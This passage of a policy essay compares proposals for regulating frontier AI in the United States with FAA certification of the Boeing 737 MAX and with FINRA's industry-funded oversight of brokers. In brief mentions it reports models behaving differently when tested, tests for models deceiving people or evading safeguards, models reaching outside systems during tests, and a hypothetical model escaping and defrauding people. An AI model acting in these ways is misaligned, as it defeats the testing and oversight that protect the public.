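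The difference grows if the agency is always short of staff. If developers submit two models a month and the agency can review only one, it will have reviewed about 12 of the 24 after a year. Under the first law, developers will have released most of the other 12 without review, or will soon. Under the licensing law, all 12 will still be waiting, and a newly submitted model would wait another year. If one model in ten is unsafe, the licensing law will have held back about 11 safe models to stop one unsafe one, which is worthwhile only if the unsafe one could do great harm.

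More staff would help under either law. Congress could also choose a default between the two, such as release to a limited group of customers on day 60, with general release only after the review. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 roughly this way. But unless the law also covers internal deployment, the developer's engineers could use the model to write code or run research during the 60 days.

### Objections and replies

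One worry is regulatory capture, because a private evaluator that wants more business has a reason to please the developers it examines. The July text of FRONTIER allows a developer to pay the auditor that checks whether the developer follows its own safety framework. Supporters reply that competition can benefit the public. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, an organization that promotes private verification, argued in a statement reprinted by Capitol Releases that fixed rules cannot keep up with AI, but that verifiers answerable for real outcomes could. Whether competition benefits the public depends on who chooses the evaluators. Anthropic's framework warns that companies may shop for the most generous evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common industry fund could pay them. Evaluators would then have much less to gain from leniency.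 SAFE uses government evaluators instead of private ones, but those who spend years inside a company may also come to share its views or hope to work there.

Large developers might also benefit from rules that only they can afford to follow. To address this concern, FRONTIER's sponsors exempt smaller companies from the strictest duties, which a supporter quoted by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office said would spare them "unnecessary federal red tape." The exemption makes sense as long as small companies cannot build dangerous models.

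Critics of regulation also fear delay, and Amodei's essay calling for aviation-style testing of AI gives them some support. In it, he complains that new drugs spend seven or eight years in the American and European approval systems, and he argues that faster AI research will overload those systems unless governments reform them. He says he worries more about rules being too slow when they cover what AI helps to discover, and more about rules being too weak when they cover AI itself. The distinction is reasonable, because a frontier model can threaten people who never chose to use it, but it does not explain how an AI regulator would avoid the same backlog. The best answer is that the regulator would have far fewer products to examine, because the bills cover only a handful of developers.

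Competition with China is the most common reason given for moving fast. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that President Trump sees the industry as critical to global competition. An American license would not bind a Chinese developer that publishes its weights at home. The strength of this objection depends on the stage at which the law applies. A 60-day review before release delays sales but lets the developer's researchers keep working with the model. Limits on training or internal use slow the research itself, so the objection is stronger against SAFE's limits on the growth of capabilities and against Amodei's 60- to 90-day wait. Amodei accepts part of the argument and rejects a general pause because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. Casar makes the opposite criticism, that slowing down is not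 enough.

Officials could abuse the power to block a model. They might punish a developer that criticized them, or favor one with friends in the White House. Judge Rita Lin's finding that the government had retaliated against Anthropic shows that this risk is real. Anthropic's framework would require an agency to treat models of equal ability alike and would give developers a fast route to court. A statute with fixed grounds and an appeal would probably leave officials less room for favoritism than the export order and private pressure of 2026 did, though it would not remove the risk. SAFE's power to limit the pace of progress would need especially clear grounds, since officials could use it to hold back one developer while its competitors caught up.

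### Prospects in the Congress of 2027

Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills in the Senate need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. Overriding a veto by Trump would take two-thirds of each chamber, including about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

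The president has given little indication that he would sign a strict law. In September he called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax," WLRN reported, and he has encouraged the industry to police itself, according to AP. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring expects support from both parties to create some openings but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. SAFE, the American AI Security Act and the AI Kill Switch Act each already have a Republican sponsor.

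Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to start again. Lieu wants his bill passed before then. He is well placed to try again if it fails, because House Democrats have elected him to their fourth-highest post. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on FRONTIER in November and thought its provisions might reach a floor vote in December as part of a larger package. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) quotes him calling the process "frustratingly slow." In the new House, some incoming committee leaders are already lobbying against a special panel on AI because they want their own committees to keep control of the subject.

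Most of SAFE's measures would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the commerce secretary would gain emergency powers almost at once. If Trump signed it in July 2027, the main rules would take effect in January 2029, the month his term ends.

Democrats gained six governorships, and Lau and colleagues expect some states to move faster than Congress. Technology companies want one national standard to replace state laws, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that their campaign for one has suffered a series of defeats. MONITOR, SAFE and the revised FRONTIER would all leave stronger state laws in place. If California also adopted the shutdown power it proposed in November, the state could order a shutdown even when the developer had satisfied the federal regulator.

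## Boeing and the Federal Aviation Administration

Dario Amodei's model for an AI regulator is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve the design of every American airliner before airlines can use it. The FAA has the legal power to approve designs, but the manufacturer's employees do most of the checking. Under this arrangement, flying became extremely safe, but the FAA also approved the Boeing 737 MAX, two of which crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

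### How delegated certification works

A manufacturer has to show that its design meets the FAA's rules, and the FAA has to confirm that it does. Federal law lets the agency delegate much of that review, so an engineer employed by Boeing can review a test or a safety analysis on the FAA's behalf and declare that it complies. The FAA's own staff are supposed to review new or safety-critical features, and the agency issues the final certificate.

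The FAA has delegated work in this way for more than 50 years, according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation. Aircraft grew more complex, and the people who understood a design best worked for the company that made it. The agency also had far too few people. Its Boeing oversight office had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers, while Boeing had about 1,500 employees authorized to act for the FAA. In 2018, four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification work on their own aircraft.

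After 2005 the FAA began delegating authority to companies, which chose and managed the engineers who exercised it, under a program called Organization Designation Authorization. Previously the FAA had appointed individual engineers, many of them company employees, and dealt with them directly. Boeing's managers now stood between those engineers and the FAA's specialists, so the FAA received fewer routine questions but also heard fewer doubts. An engineer who had worked under both systems told *The Seattle Times* that under the old one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" for failing to decide as the FAA would.

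Manufacturers wanted the program to grow, but the unions representing FAA staff objected. In February 2017, a month before the FAA certified the MAX, three unions warned the agency against moving its engineers from early reviews to later audits. They argued that a company with a lot of money at stake would sometimes misjudge its own designs, and that an audit months or years later would probably miss the error.

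### An old certificate and new software

In 2011 Boeing faced competition from a more fuel-efficient Airbus and decided it had no time to design a new aircraft. Instead it modified the 737, which the FAA had first certified in 1967. Under the FAA's rule for changed products, the unaffected parts of a modified aircraft can keep their earlier approval. Boeing also wanted pilots of the previous 737 to be able to switch to the new version, the 737 MAX, without simulator training.

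The MAX's larger engines had to sit farther forward and higher on the wings. In some steep maneuvers this pushed the nose up and made the control column feel slacker than the rules allowed. To correct this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS. When a sensor showed the aircraft meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail, to push the nose down.

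In the first design, MCAS acted only at high speed, when the aircraft was both at a steep angle and under the extra force of a hard turn. It could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees. In March 2016, after test pilots found that the MAX handled badly near a stall at low speed, Boeing let MCAS act at low speeds too and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. MCAS could now act without a hard turn, so one faulty sensor could trigger it in ordinary flight. It could also act again after the pilot had corrected it.

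Boeing already had a safer version of MCAS on its refueling tanker for the US Air Force. That version used at least two sensors and acted only once each time it was triggered, and the pilot could stop it by pulling back on the controls. The MAX has two of these sensors, but its MCAS used only one on each flight.

### What Boeing knew and what the FAA heard

Boeing had evidence of the danger as early as 2012, when one of its test pilots took more than 10 seconds to respond to a wrong activation of MCAS in a simulator and judged the result "catastrophic." Boeing recorded this in internal documents six times between 2015 and 2018. In December 2015 a Boeing engineer authorized to act for the FAA asked colleagues whether the failure of a single sensor could make MCAS activate wrongly. In June 2016 the same engineer raised a concern about repeated activation. A colleague replied that it was not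 a safety issue, although a pilot fighting MCAS might end up with the stabilizer badly out of position. Neither Boeing nor its authorized engineers reported any of this to the FAA, because no rule required them to.

Boeing employees also had a reason to make MCAS sound familiar. According to notes of a 2013 meeting, presenting it as a new function might bring "greater certification and training impact." Those at the meeting decided to describe it outside the company as an addition to an existing system, and an authorized engineer agreed. Boeing later told the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee that it had mentioned MCAS to regulators many times and described it as new. The two accounts can both be true, since Boeing could disclose that MCAS existed while playing down its importance.

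On March 30, 2016, about three hours after a meeting at which senior managers approved the more powerful version of MCAS, Boeing's chief technical pilot for the 737 asked the FAA to let the company remove MCAS from the pilots' manual. The FAA official who agreed did not know about the redesign, and the committee could not establish whether the chief technical pilot knew. Boeing admitted in a 2021 settlement with the Justice Department that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS, but a jury acquitted the chief technical pilot of fraud in 2022.

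The FAA's flight-test staff had heard about the changes, but the engineers responsible for certifying the aircraft had not, Courthouse News reported, citing a 2020 review by the Transportation Department's inspector general. The review also faulted Boeing for not submitting certification documents on the changes, according to AINonline's *IG Report Says Boeing Withheld Max Data from FAA* (2020).

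The Joint Authorities Technical Review was a panel of experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities. Its report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), found that the description of MCAS was scattered across several documents, some of which Boeing had not updated after the redesign. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard analysis, too late to influence the design.

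The FAA at first kept approval of two safety analyses that covered MCAS. It delegated one approval to Boeing in December 2016 and the other in January 2017, and certified the aircraft on March 8. Over the whole project, Boeing's share of the certification plans rose from 28 of 87 in 2013 to 79 of 91 by November 2016. Boeing had most of the real authority over the plans, although the FAA still had formal authority over all of them.

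### How Boeing classified the risk

Aviation rules require stronger protection against failures with worse consequences. Boeing classed a wrongful activation of MCAS as at most "hazardous," one step below "catastrophic." A hazardous failure may happen no more than about once in 10 million flight hours. Boeing's analysis assumed only a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in the part of its flying range where the failure mattered. MCAS could therefore fail once in 10,000 hours and still meet the limit, since 1/10,000 × 1/1,000 is one in 10 million. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that the one-in-1,000 figure came from guidance for choosing flight tests and that using it was not a standard way to meet the limit.

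The classification also assumed that pilots would react in about four seconds. If they took more than 10 seconds, as a Boeing test pilot had, the failure was catastrophic. FAA guidance says that no single fault should be able to cause a catastrophe, so a realistic assumption about pilots would have ruled out relying on one sensor. Boeing's engineers chose the four-second assumption, and the FAA did not see the details behind it.

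### The crashes and the grounding

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor triggered MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabilizer, but the captain did not record this in the maintenance log. The next day the same aircraft took off with a different crew. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

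The FAA responded with an emergency directive that reminded pilots how to handle a runaway stabilizer but did not mention MCAS. In December an FAA analysis estimated that the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if the fault was not fixed. The agency let the plane keep flying while Boeing worked on new software, and a draft FAA review in February 2019 found no breach of the rules in the certification of MCAS. On March 10 an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing 157 people. The FAA was the last civil aviation authority to ground the aircraft, on March 13, and the worldwide grounding lasted 20 months, according to NBC San Diego.

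### Ignorance, pressure and capture

The FAA's certification engineers never saw the evidence about MCAS that would have alarmed them. This explains the FAA's failure on MCAS better than regulatory capture, which the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee blamed. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that a full description of MCAS would probably have led the FAA to examine the new use of the stabilizer and discover that it could overpower the pilot's controls.

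Other disputes look more like capture. FAA specialists objected to how Boeing protected the MAX's rudder cables and to a change in the lightning protection on its 787. The committee found that senior FAA managers sided with Boeing against their own experts in both cases. In a later survey, 56% of respondents in the FAA's certification service said that outside pressure interfered with safety decisions. Only a quarter of the FAA's aviation safety staff answered that survey, so unhappy employees may be overrepresented.

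In November 2016 Boeing surveyed more than 520 of its authorized engineers, and 39% said they had experienced undue pressure. Of these, 80% had experienced it more than once. Asked about this in Congress, Boeing's chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, stressed that 97% understood how to report such pressure. But 29% were worried about the consequences of doing so.

The FAA had also been slow to punish the company. In 2015 Boeing signed a settlement over earlier failures to follow the rules. The settlement exposed it to up to $24 million in further penalties if it did not improve, an amount a company of its size could easily afford. *The Washington Post* reported in 2019 that Boeing had missed some of its obligations and that the FAA had not imposed the penalties.

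Republicans on the House committee put less blame on the FAA. In Air Freight News' *Ranking members Graves & Graves statement* (2020), two of them said that the agency had followed its process but had relied on assumptions that it and Boeing now had to reconsider. The Department of Transportation's inspector general agreed in 2021 that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but concluded that the process did not make Boeing's authorized staff independent enough. If so, following the old rules more strictly would not have prevented the crashes.

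### The 2020 law and the missing bolts

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020, with provisions that closely match what went wrong with MCAS. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about safety-critical systems, including any that move the flight controls without a pilot's command. The FAA must approve the people a company picks to act on the agency's behalf, and they can contact it directly. Managers who interfere with their work face penalties. Before the FAA delegates findings on a critical design feature, it must check the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will respond.

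Staff of the Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again. By then there had been two crashes, and the earlier assumption about pilots' reaction times had proved wrong.

The next failure was in the factory. On January 5, 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX minutes after takeoff from Portland, Oregon. Nobody died. The National Transportation Safety Board found that Boeing workers had removed four bolts to make a repair and that nobody had put them back or recorded their removal. It blamed Boeing's training and supervision of workers and also faulted the FAA's oversight.

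Delegation does not explain this failure well. Besides certifying a design, the FAA certifies each finished aircraft as fit to fly, and in 2019 it took that job back from Boeing for every MAX. An FAA inspector was therefore responsible for the Alaska aircraft's certificate. But the missing bolts were behind an interior panel, and Boeing had no record that would have led the inspector to look there. Taking back certification does not necessarily give a regulator more information about the product.

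The FAA then imposed a stronger penalty than its earlier fines, limiting Boeing to making 38 MAX aircraft a month. Boeing lost sales for as long as its factories failed to satisfy the agency. The FAA raised the limit to 42 in October 2025. A few weeks earlier, it had begun letting Boeing certify some finished MAX and 787 aircraft again, with Boeing and FAA inspectors working alternate weeks. This lets the FAA check whether Boeing's inspectors find as many faults as its own.

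### Why delegation worked elsewhere

One argument for delegation is the safety record of American airlines. In the 20 years before the MAX crashes, their deaths per passenger fell by 95%. From 2010 to 2018 they flew more than 10 million flights a year, and one passenger died in the whole period. The Joint Authorities Technical Review gave the FAA's certification process a major share of the credit. It noted that regulators in most countries delegate, and concluded that even extensive delegation does not by itself make flying unsafe if the regulator stays closely involved.

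Delegation does not explain all of this safety record, because pilot training, air traffic control and engines also improved. Many of the aircraft in the record also date from before the company-run program. Regulators grounded the 787, which Boeing developed under that program, after battery fires in 2013. Still, a system that routinely approved bad designs could not have produced so few deaths.

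Most certification applies a known standard to a familiar part, and decades of service have shown how such parts fail. MCAS was new to commercial aircraft, and Boeing made it more powerful late in the project, when a delay would have cost the company the most. That change needed another review by the FAA, which was instead delegating more of the work to Boeing. Engineers who had doubts had no duty to tell the FAA, and they worked for managers with a schedule to meet. No study has compared the MAX with a similar aircraft that the FAA checked itself, so how much each of these factors mattered is unknown.

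### An AI regulator that relies on developers' tests

An AI regulator that relied on developers' own tests would share several of these weaknesses. The developer's staff would know the model best and would depend on the developer for pay and promotion. The developer would choose the assumptions behind its risk assessment, such as how much skill an attacker needs to misuse the model, and a favorable assumption could lead the regulator to examine the model less closely. The developer could also present a much more capable model as an update to one that officials had already cleared, as Boeing presented MCAS as an addition to an older system.

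If companies had to report only rule violations, regulators would miss the most useful warnings. Boeing engineers asked good questions about MCAS years before the crashes, and colleagues answered them without breaking any rule. An AI law would also need to require developers to report unfavorable test results and unresolved objections, and to let their testers contact officials directly.

AI regulators would also lack some of aviation's advantages. Engineers can use data from millions of flight hours to estimate how often a sensor fails, but nobody has comparable data on how often a new model will help someone build a weapon. Some models also behave differently because they are being tested, which aircraft do not do.

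On the other hand, an AI regulator would have less need to delegate, because it would have only a handful of frontier developers to examine. A government team large enough to repeat the developers' most important tests would be expensive, but much easier to assemble than one that could replace Boeing's 1,500 authorized employees.

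## An industry-funded regulator: FINRA and the proposal to copy it for AI

A regulator that leaves testing to the companies it regulates can miss whatever they do not report. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that a separate body test frontier models. AI companies would pay most of the cost, and the federal government would supervise. He took the idea from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the private organization that regulates American stockbrokers.

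### How FINRA regulates brokers

FINRA is a not-for-profit corporation, and federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities for the public to join it. Its predecessor registered with the government in 1939, and FINRA took its present form in 2007. It oversees more than 3,200 firms, according to InvestmentNews' *FINRA last year continued its decline in regulatory actions against broker-dealers* (2026). In 2025, FINRA (2026) counted 639,723 registered representatives, the people who deal in securities for those firms.

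FINRA says it writes rules, examines firms, punishes violations and registers firms' staff. Its members pay for this through fees. FINRA also collects fines, but it can spend that money only on purposes such as educating investors, training staff and rebuilding reserves, according to its *Report on Use of 2025 Fine Monies*. This restriction reduces the temptation to fine firms in order to cover ordinary costs.

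FINRA makes most decisions itself, but the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, can overrule it. FINRA must submit its proposed rules to the SEC, which can reject most of them before they take effect and can rewrite existing ones. If the SEC misses its deadline for deciding on a proposal, the law treats the rule as approved. A firm that FINRA punishes can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC, which can cancel or reduce the penalty, and then to a federal court.

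### What the examiners missed

In December 2008 Bernard Madoff confessed to running an enormous Ponzi scheme, in which he paid earlier investors with later investors' money. FINRA and its predecessor had examined his brokerage at least every other year for 20 years, according to FINRA's *Testimony Before the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs*. The examiners focused mainly on areas such as the firm's finances and internal controls. FINRA had authority only over the brokerage, but the fraud was in Madoff's investment advisory business. In February 2009 the SEC accused another financier, R. Allen Stanford, of a fraud involving certificates of deposit from his bank in Antigua.

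FINRA's board appointed a committee in April 2009 to find out what had gone wrong, particularly in the examinations of the two men's firms (FINRA, 2009). The committee found that staff had repeatedly failed to investigate tips about Stanford's alleged $7 billion fraud. According to American Banker's *Finra Reforms Urged to Catch Scammers*, examiners were poorly trained in their own investigative powers and had no procedure for taking serious allegations to senior managers. The committee recommended clearer and wider jurisdiction. Investment Executive reported that it also told FINRA to end its "near-total reliance on data provided by member firms."

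The SEC had also missed Madoff's fraud. A September 2009 review by its inspector general found that SEC examiners never got trading data from an independent source to compare with Madoff's client statements (SEC, 2009). If they had, they would probably have discovered that the trades were fictitious. Industry funding cannot fully explain FINRA's failure, because a government agency made a similar mistake. Having two regulators added little protection when neither checked the firm's account against outside records.

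Critics also accuse FINRA of going easy on the firms that fund it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) collects several of their complaints. Brad Bennett, a former FINRA enforcement chief, has said that some large brokerages find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. FINRA can also label high-risk firms "restricted," but it labeled none in the first year it had this power, although SLCG Economic Consulting found at least 13 that seemed to qualify. SLCG advises lawyers in securities cases, so it is not neutral, but it used public records that others can check.

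The recent fall in enforcement is harder to interpret. FINRA filed 127 fewer formal disciplinary actions in 2025 than in 2024, a drop of about 23%, according to a law firm's analysis in InvestmentNews' *Small B-Ds still get plenty of FINRA's ire*. FINRA imposed $74.2 million in fines, more than a third of it on Robinhood. Brian Rubin, a lawyer who studies these figures, told InvestmentNews that the stock market had done well, there were fewer firms, and FINRA was settling more problems without formal action. But enforcement could also have fallen because FINRA had grown too friendly with the firms it regulates.

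### Alpine's challenge to FINRA

In 2022 FINRA sanctioned a member, Alpine Securities, and ordered it to stop violating FINRA's rules. Alpine sued, arguing that FINRA's structure was unconstitutional. While the suit was pending, FINRA concluded that Alpine had disobeyed the order and moved to expel it. Alpine could ask the SEC to review an expulsion, but the expulsion would take effect before any review, according to Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law.

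In November 2024, the D.C. Circuit stopped FINRA from expelling Alpine before the government had reviewed the decision. The court relied on the private nondelegation doctrine, which generally requires the government to supervise a private body that a statute has given a regulatory role. National Law Review's *Alpine v. FINRA Big News* (2024) quotes the court's finding that Alpine would probably succeed in arguing that an expulsion without prior review broke this rule. The judges were unanimous on that point but split 2–1 on FINRA's wider authority, according to Sidley's *Securities Enforcement and Regulatory Update* (2024). They did not decide whether the Constitution requires the government to appoint FINRA's officials.

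The ruling left FINRA with nearly all its powers, but it matters for any private AI regulator. Refusing to let a company sell its main product is about as severe as expelling a broker, so a court might require a government agency to review the refusal before it took effect.

### Hassabis's standards body

Hassabis would have the body set thresholds on capability tests and update them as AI improves. Any model that met the thresholds would count as frontier-class, whether American or foreign, open-weight or closed. Less capable models from startups and universities would be exempt. The board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source AI. Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*).

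At first, developers would voluntarily submit their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests were shown to work, a frontier model would have to pass them before it could be deployed in the United States. Hassabis wrote that this requirement could follow quickly, but he gave no date and did not say who would decide that the tests were ready. He also did not say what would happen if the body did not finish a review in time, or how a developer could appeal.

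The tests would cover hacking, biological threats and other serious dangers, including signs that a model was deceiving people or trying to get around its safeguards. Federal agencies and the national laboratories would help where national security was involved. The body would update its tests perhaps every quarter, at first in consultation with the developers. Later it would write its own tests and keep them secret, so that developers could not train models to do well on them. That would be an improvement on FINRA's past reliance on its members' data, but in the early period developers would still help write the tests for their own models.

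If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers. A developer that slows down alone loses customers to its rivals, so each has a reason to wait for the others. A common supervisor could get all of them to slow down at once. Without a supervisor, an agreement among competitors to hold back products could violate antitrust law. But a slowdown could also protect the established companies from a new rival, so someone other than the members would need to approve it and decide when it ended. The essay does not explain how the body would enforce a slowdown on work inside companies, which a review before release cannot control.

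Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed the idea, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk both called it thoughtful. Kahn reported that Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, said he understood the practical case for a voluntary start but wanted a precise plan for making the system mandatory. Bengio also wanted independent audits of whether companies had met the standards.

### Private regulators that compete

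FINRA has no competitor, so a broker cannot leave it for a more lenient or more efficient regulator. Clark and Hadfield (2020), in *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, suggested licensing several private regulators and requiring AI companies to buy the services of one. The government would set the required results, such as an acceptable accident rate for self-driving cars. The private regulators would compete to find the best ways to achieve those results, and the government would audit the regulators and could revoke their licenses.

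*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2023) proposes that elected governments decide how much risk the public should bear, and that AI companies be required to buy the services of private specialists who work out how to test for it. The paper presents this as a solution to two problems. The first, which it calls a technical deficit, is that governments struggle to turn broad goals into technical requirements fast enough. The second is the democratic deficit created when the job is left to industry, because private companies then decide how much risk the public takes on. Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be one of the companies required to buy these services.

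The plan depends on the government being able to measure results. Accident rates work for cars because accidents are common enough to count. Ten years without an AI-assisted pandemic could mean that a private regulator was good at preventing them, or that nobody had tried to cause one. Competition might then reward the least demanding regulator. Clark and Hadfield themselves pointed to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis and to Boeing's 737 MAX as warnings. They found more encouraging examples in private certification of medical devices and in the regulation of British lawyers.

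How the government pays private regulators also matters. *Both eyes open* (2023) models competition among these regulators and warns against rewarding them only for catching unsafe behavior, since companies would adapt to how closely their regulator looked. It recommends a steady reward that the government withholds when a regulator misses something it should have caught.

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who later advised the Trump administration on AI, proposes a system that developers could choose to join. A government commission would license private certifiers, which would write safety standards and audit developers every year. A certified developer could not be sued for harm that other people caused by misusing its models. It would lose this protection if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. It would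 remain liable for harm from its own use of a model, for example if a model escaped during an internal test and defrauded people.

Ball adds a collective penalty to discourage developers from choosing a lax certifier. Suppose companies A and B both use certifier C because it is known to be lenient, and B's model then causes a disaster that C should have prevented. The commission can revoke C's license, which ends legal protection for both A and B. But there are so few frontier developers that two or three sharing a certifier could make up half the industry, and the commission might hesitate to expose them all to lawsuits at once.

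Whether developers would join depends on how much they fear being sued. If a developer sees a 1% chance each year of having to pay $5 billion over misuse, the protection is worth about $50 million a year, and even a strict certifier may be worth paying. If courts rarely blame developers for what users do, and the chance is 0.1%, the protection is worth only $5 million a year. Victims could no longer recover damages from a certified developer that had been merely careless. Ball suggests that lawmakers could limit the protection to smaller harms, such as property damage below $500 million.

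By June 2026 Ball was also considering making certification mandatory for the largest developers, or having the government buy only from certified ones. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he accepted the objection that auditors would at first mostly check whether a company followed its own safety plan. He answered that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent plan and that the companies are best placed to try. Congress has since taken up the FRONTIER Act, which includes a version of licensed private assessors.

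### The draft order and the "DMV for AI"

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent helped develop a government plan similar to Hassabis's. In May, before either plan became public, President Trump canceled the signing of an order on government review of models after a last-minute call from David Sacks, his former AI adviser. Mint's *Inside the White House tussle to sway Trump on AI* reports that this surprised and annoyed Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. According to Gulf News' *Who killed Trump's AI order?*, Sacks feared that a voluntary review might become mandatory. Trump signed a weaker order in June.

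Bessent's plan would create an independent regulator reporting to the SEC. Wiles was reviewing it by mid-July, according to *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted in Claims Journal. The plan was meant to satisfy both banks worried about hacking and AI companies tired of improvised decisions like the export order against Anthropic. Bloomberg could not establish who would fund the regulator, what tests it would use or how far the SEC's role would extend. The SEC's existing powers over self-regulatory organizations concern securities, and AI models are not securities.

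Sacks at first said that a self-regulatory body had merit and was better than direct government regulation. In August, during an online argument with Anthropic's Dario Amodei, he attacked the idea of any AI regulatory agency as "a DMV for AI." The DMV, or Department of Motor Vehicles, is the state office that issues driver's licenses and is notorious for long waits. Sacks predicted that models would sit in queues for approval while Chinese companies faced no such delay. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, replied that most people support licensing drivers, and that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules.

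The worry about queues is reasonable if the regulator is short of staff, but industry funding is supposed to prevent that shortage. Sacks was also right that voluntary review could become mandatory, since Hassabis openly intends it to.

In late August, The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls* reported that officials had circulated a draft order calling for a self-regulatory organization for frontier developers, but the order had stalled. Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*, reported that the administration was still undecided about how to regulate AI. Sacks's opposition may have contributed to the delay, but he aimed the DMV remark at Amodei's call for regulation, not at this draft.

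### The September accord

On September 29 Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a two-page accord that relies on the companies to police themselves. It came after Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had disclosed that their models had reached outside systems during tests. Infosecurity Magazine lists four layers of control that each company should have:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and behavior during training and deployment, including whether it breaks into other systems.
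2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord's controls apply during training, so it reaches further into a company than a review before release would. But the auditor judges whether the controls are "operating as intended," in the wording quoted by The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026). A company with weak controls could pass if they worked as it intended.

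Trump called the accord "morally binding" and suggested that a committee of about ten people would oversee it, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn the four steps into law later. AP noted that the companies were already taking some of these steps or had promised to.

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, welcomed the accord's flexibility and pointed out that the Federal Trade Commission, which punishes companies for deceiving the public, might act against a signatory that broke its published promises. But Cato noted that the accord does not specify what penalties the government may impose, whether a good audit protects a company from them, or what happens to a new developer that never signed. The government does not license auditors, and companies choose their own.

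On December 3, officials and the companies set deadlines for all four layers. By December 31, each company is to form its internal team, announce how it will put its controls in place, and hire its auditor. The minimum standards for those controls are due on January 31, 2027, and the companies also aim to hold a board committee meeting to review compliance by then, CNA reported. A company may therefore have to choose its auditor before it has settled those standards.

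An earlier set of voluntary promises gives some idea of what to expect from the new accord. In 2023 leading AI companies made safety commitments to President Biden, and a review a year later found progress on security testing but less on public reporting. After the 2024 election, FedScoop asked 16 signatories whether they would keep their promises, and only some said they would (*Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*). The new accord has dates and outside auditors, which should make a broken promise easier to notice.

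| Arrangement | Who sets the standard | Who must take part | Main penalty | Government's role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FINRA | FINRA, with SEC approval | Nearly all brokers serving the public | Fines, suspension or expulsion | SEC can change rules and overturn penalties |
| Hassabis's standards body | The body | Nobody at first; later all frontier developers selling in the US | Eventually, no access to the US market | Federal oversight and help with testing |
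| Hadfield and Clark's markets | Government sets results; private regulators choose methods | All companies the law covers | Set by the private regulator | Licenses and audits regulators |
| Ball's certifiers (2025) | Each certifier | Nobody | Loss of protection from lawsuits | Licenses certifiers |
| September accord | The companies | Signatories, by promise | None specified | Not defined |

### Thousands of brokers and a handful of developers

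If FINRA expels one of its 3,200 firms, customers can move to another and FINRA loses about 0.03% of its membership. If five frontier developers shared an AI regulator's costs equally, expelling one would cut the regulator's budget by a fifth, and two developers acting together could threaten two-fifths of it. A fixed levy that developers had to pay even while barred from the market would remove most of this pressure on the regulator.

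One clear advantage of having so few developers is that the regulator could station people at each of them all year instead of examining them every year or two. In this respect, the American nuclear industry's inspectorate, which also watches a small group of companies, may be a closer model than FINRA.

Expulsion would also affect an AI developer differently than a broker. A broker that FINRA expels can no longer deal with the public, so it loses nearly all its business. As long as Hassabis's scheme was voluntary, an expelled developer would lose little except prestige. Once passing became mandatory, it would lose its American customers, but it could still train models, use them internally and perhaps sell abroad. The government might also be reluctant to lose a developer whose models it used for defense. Smaller penalties, such as a ban on one model or a limit on new customers, would be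 more credible.

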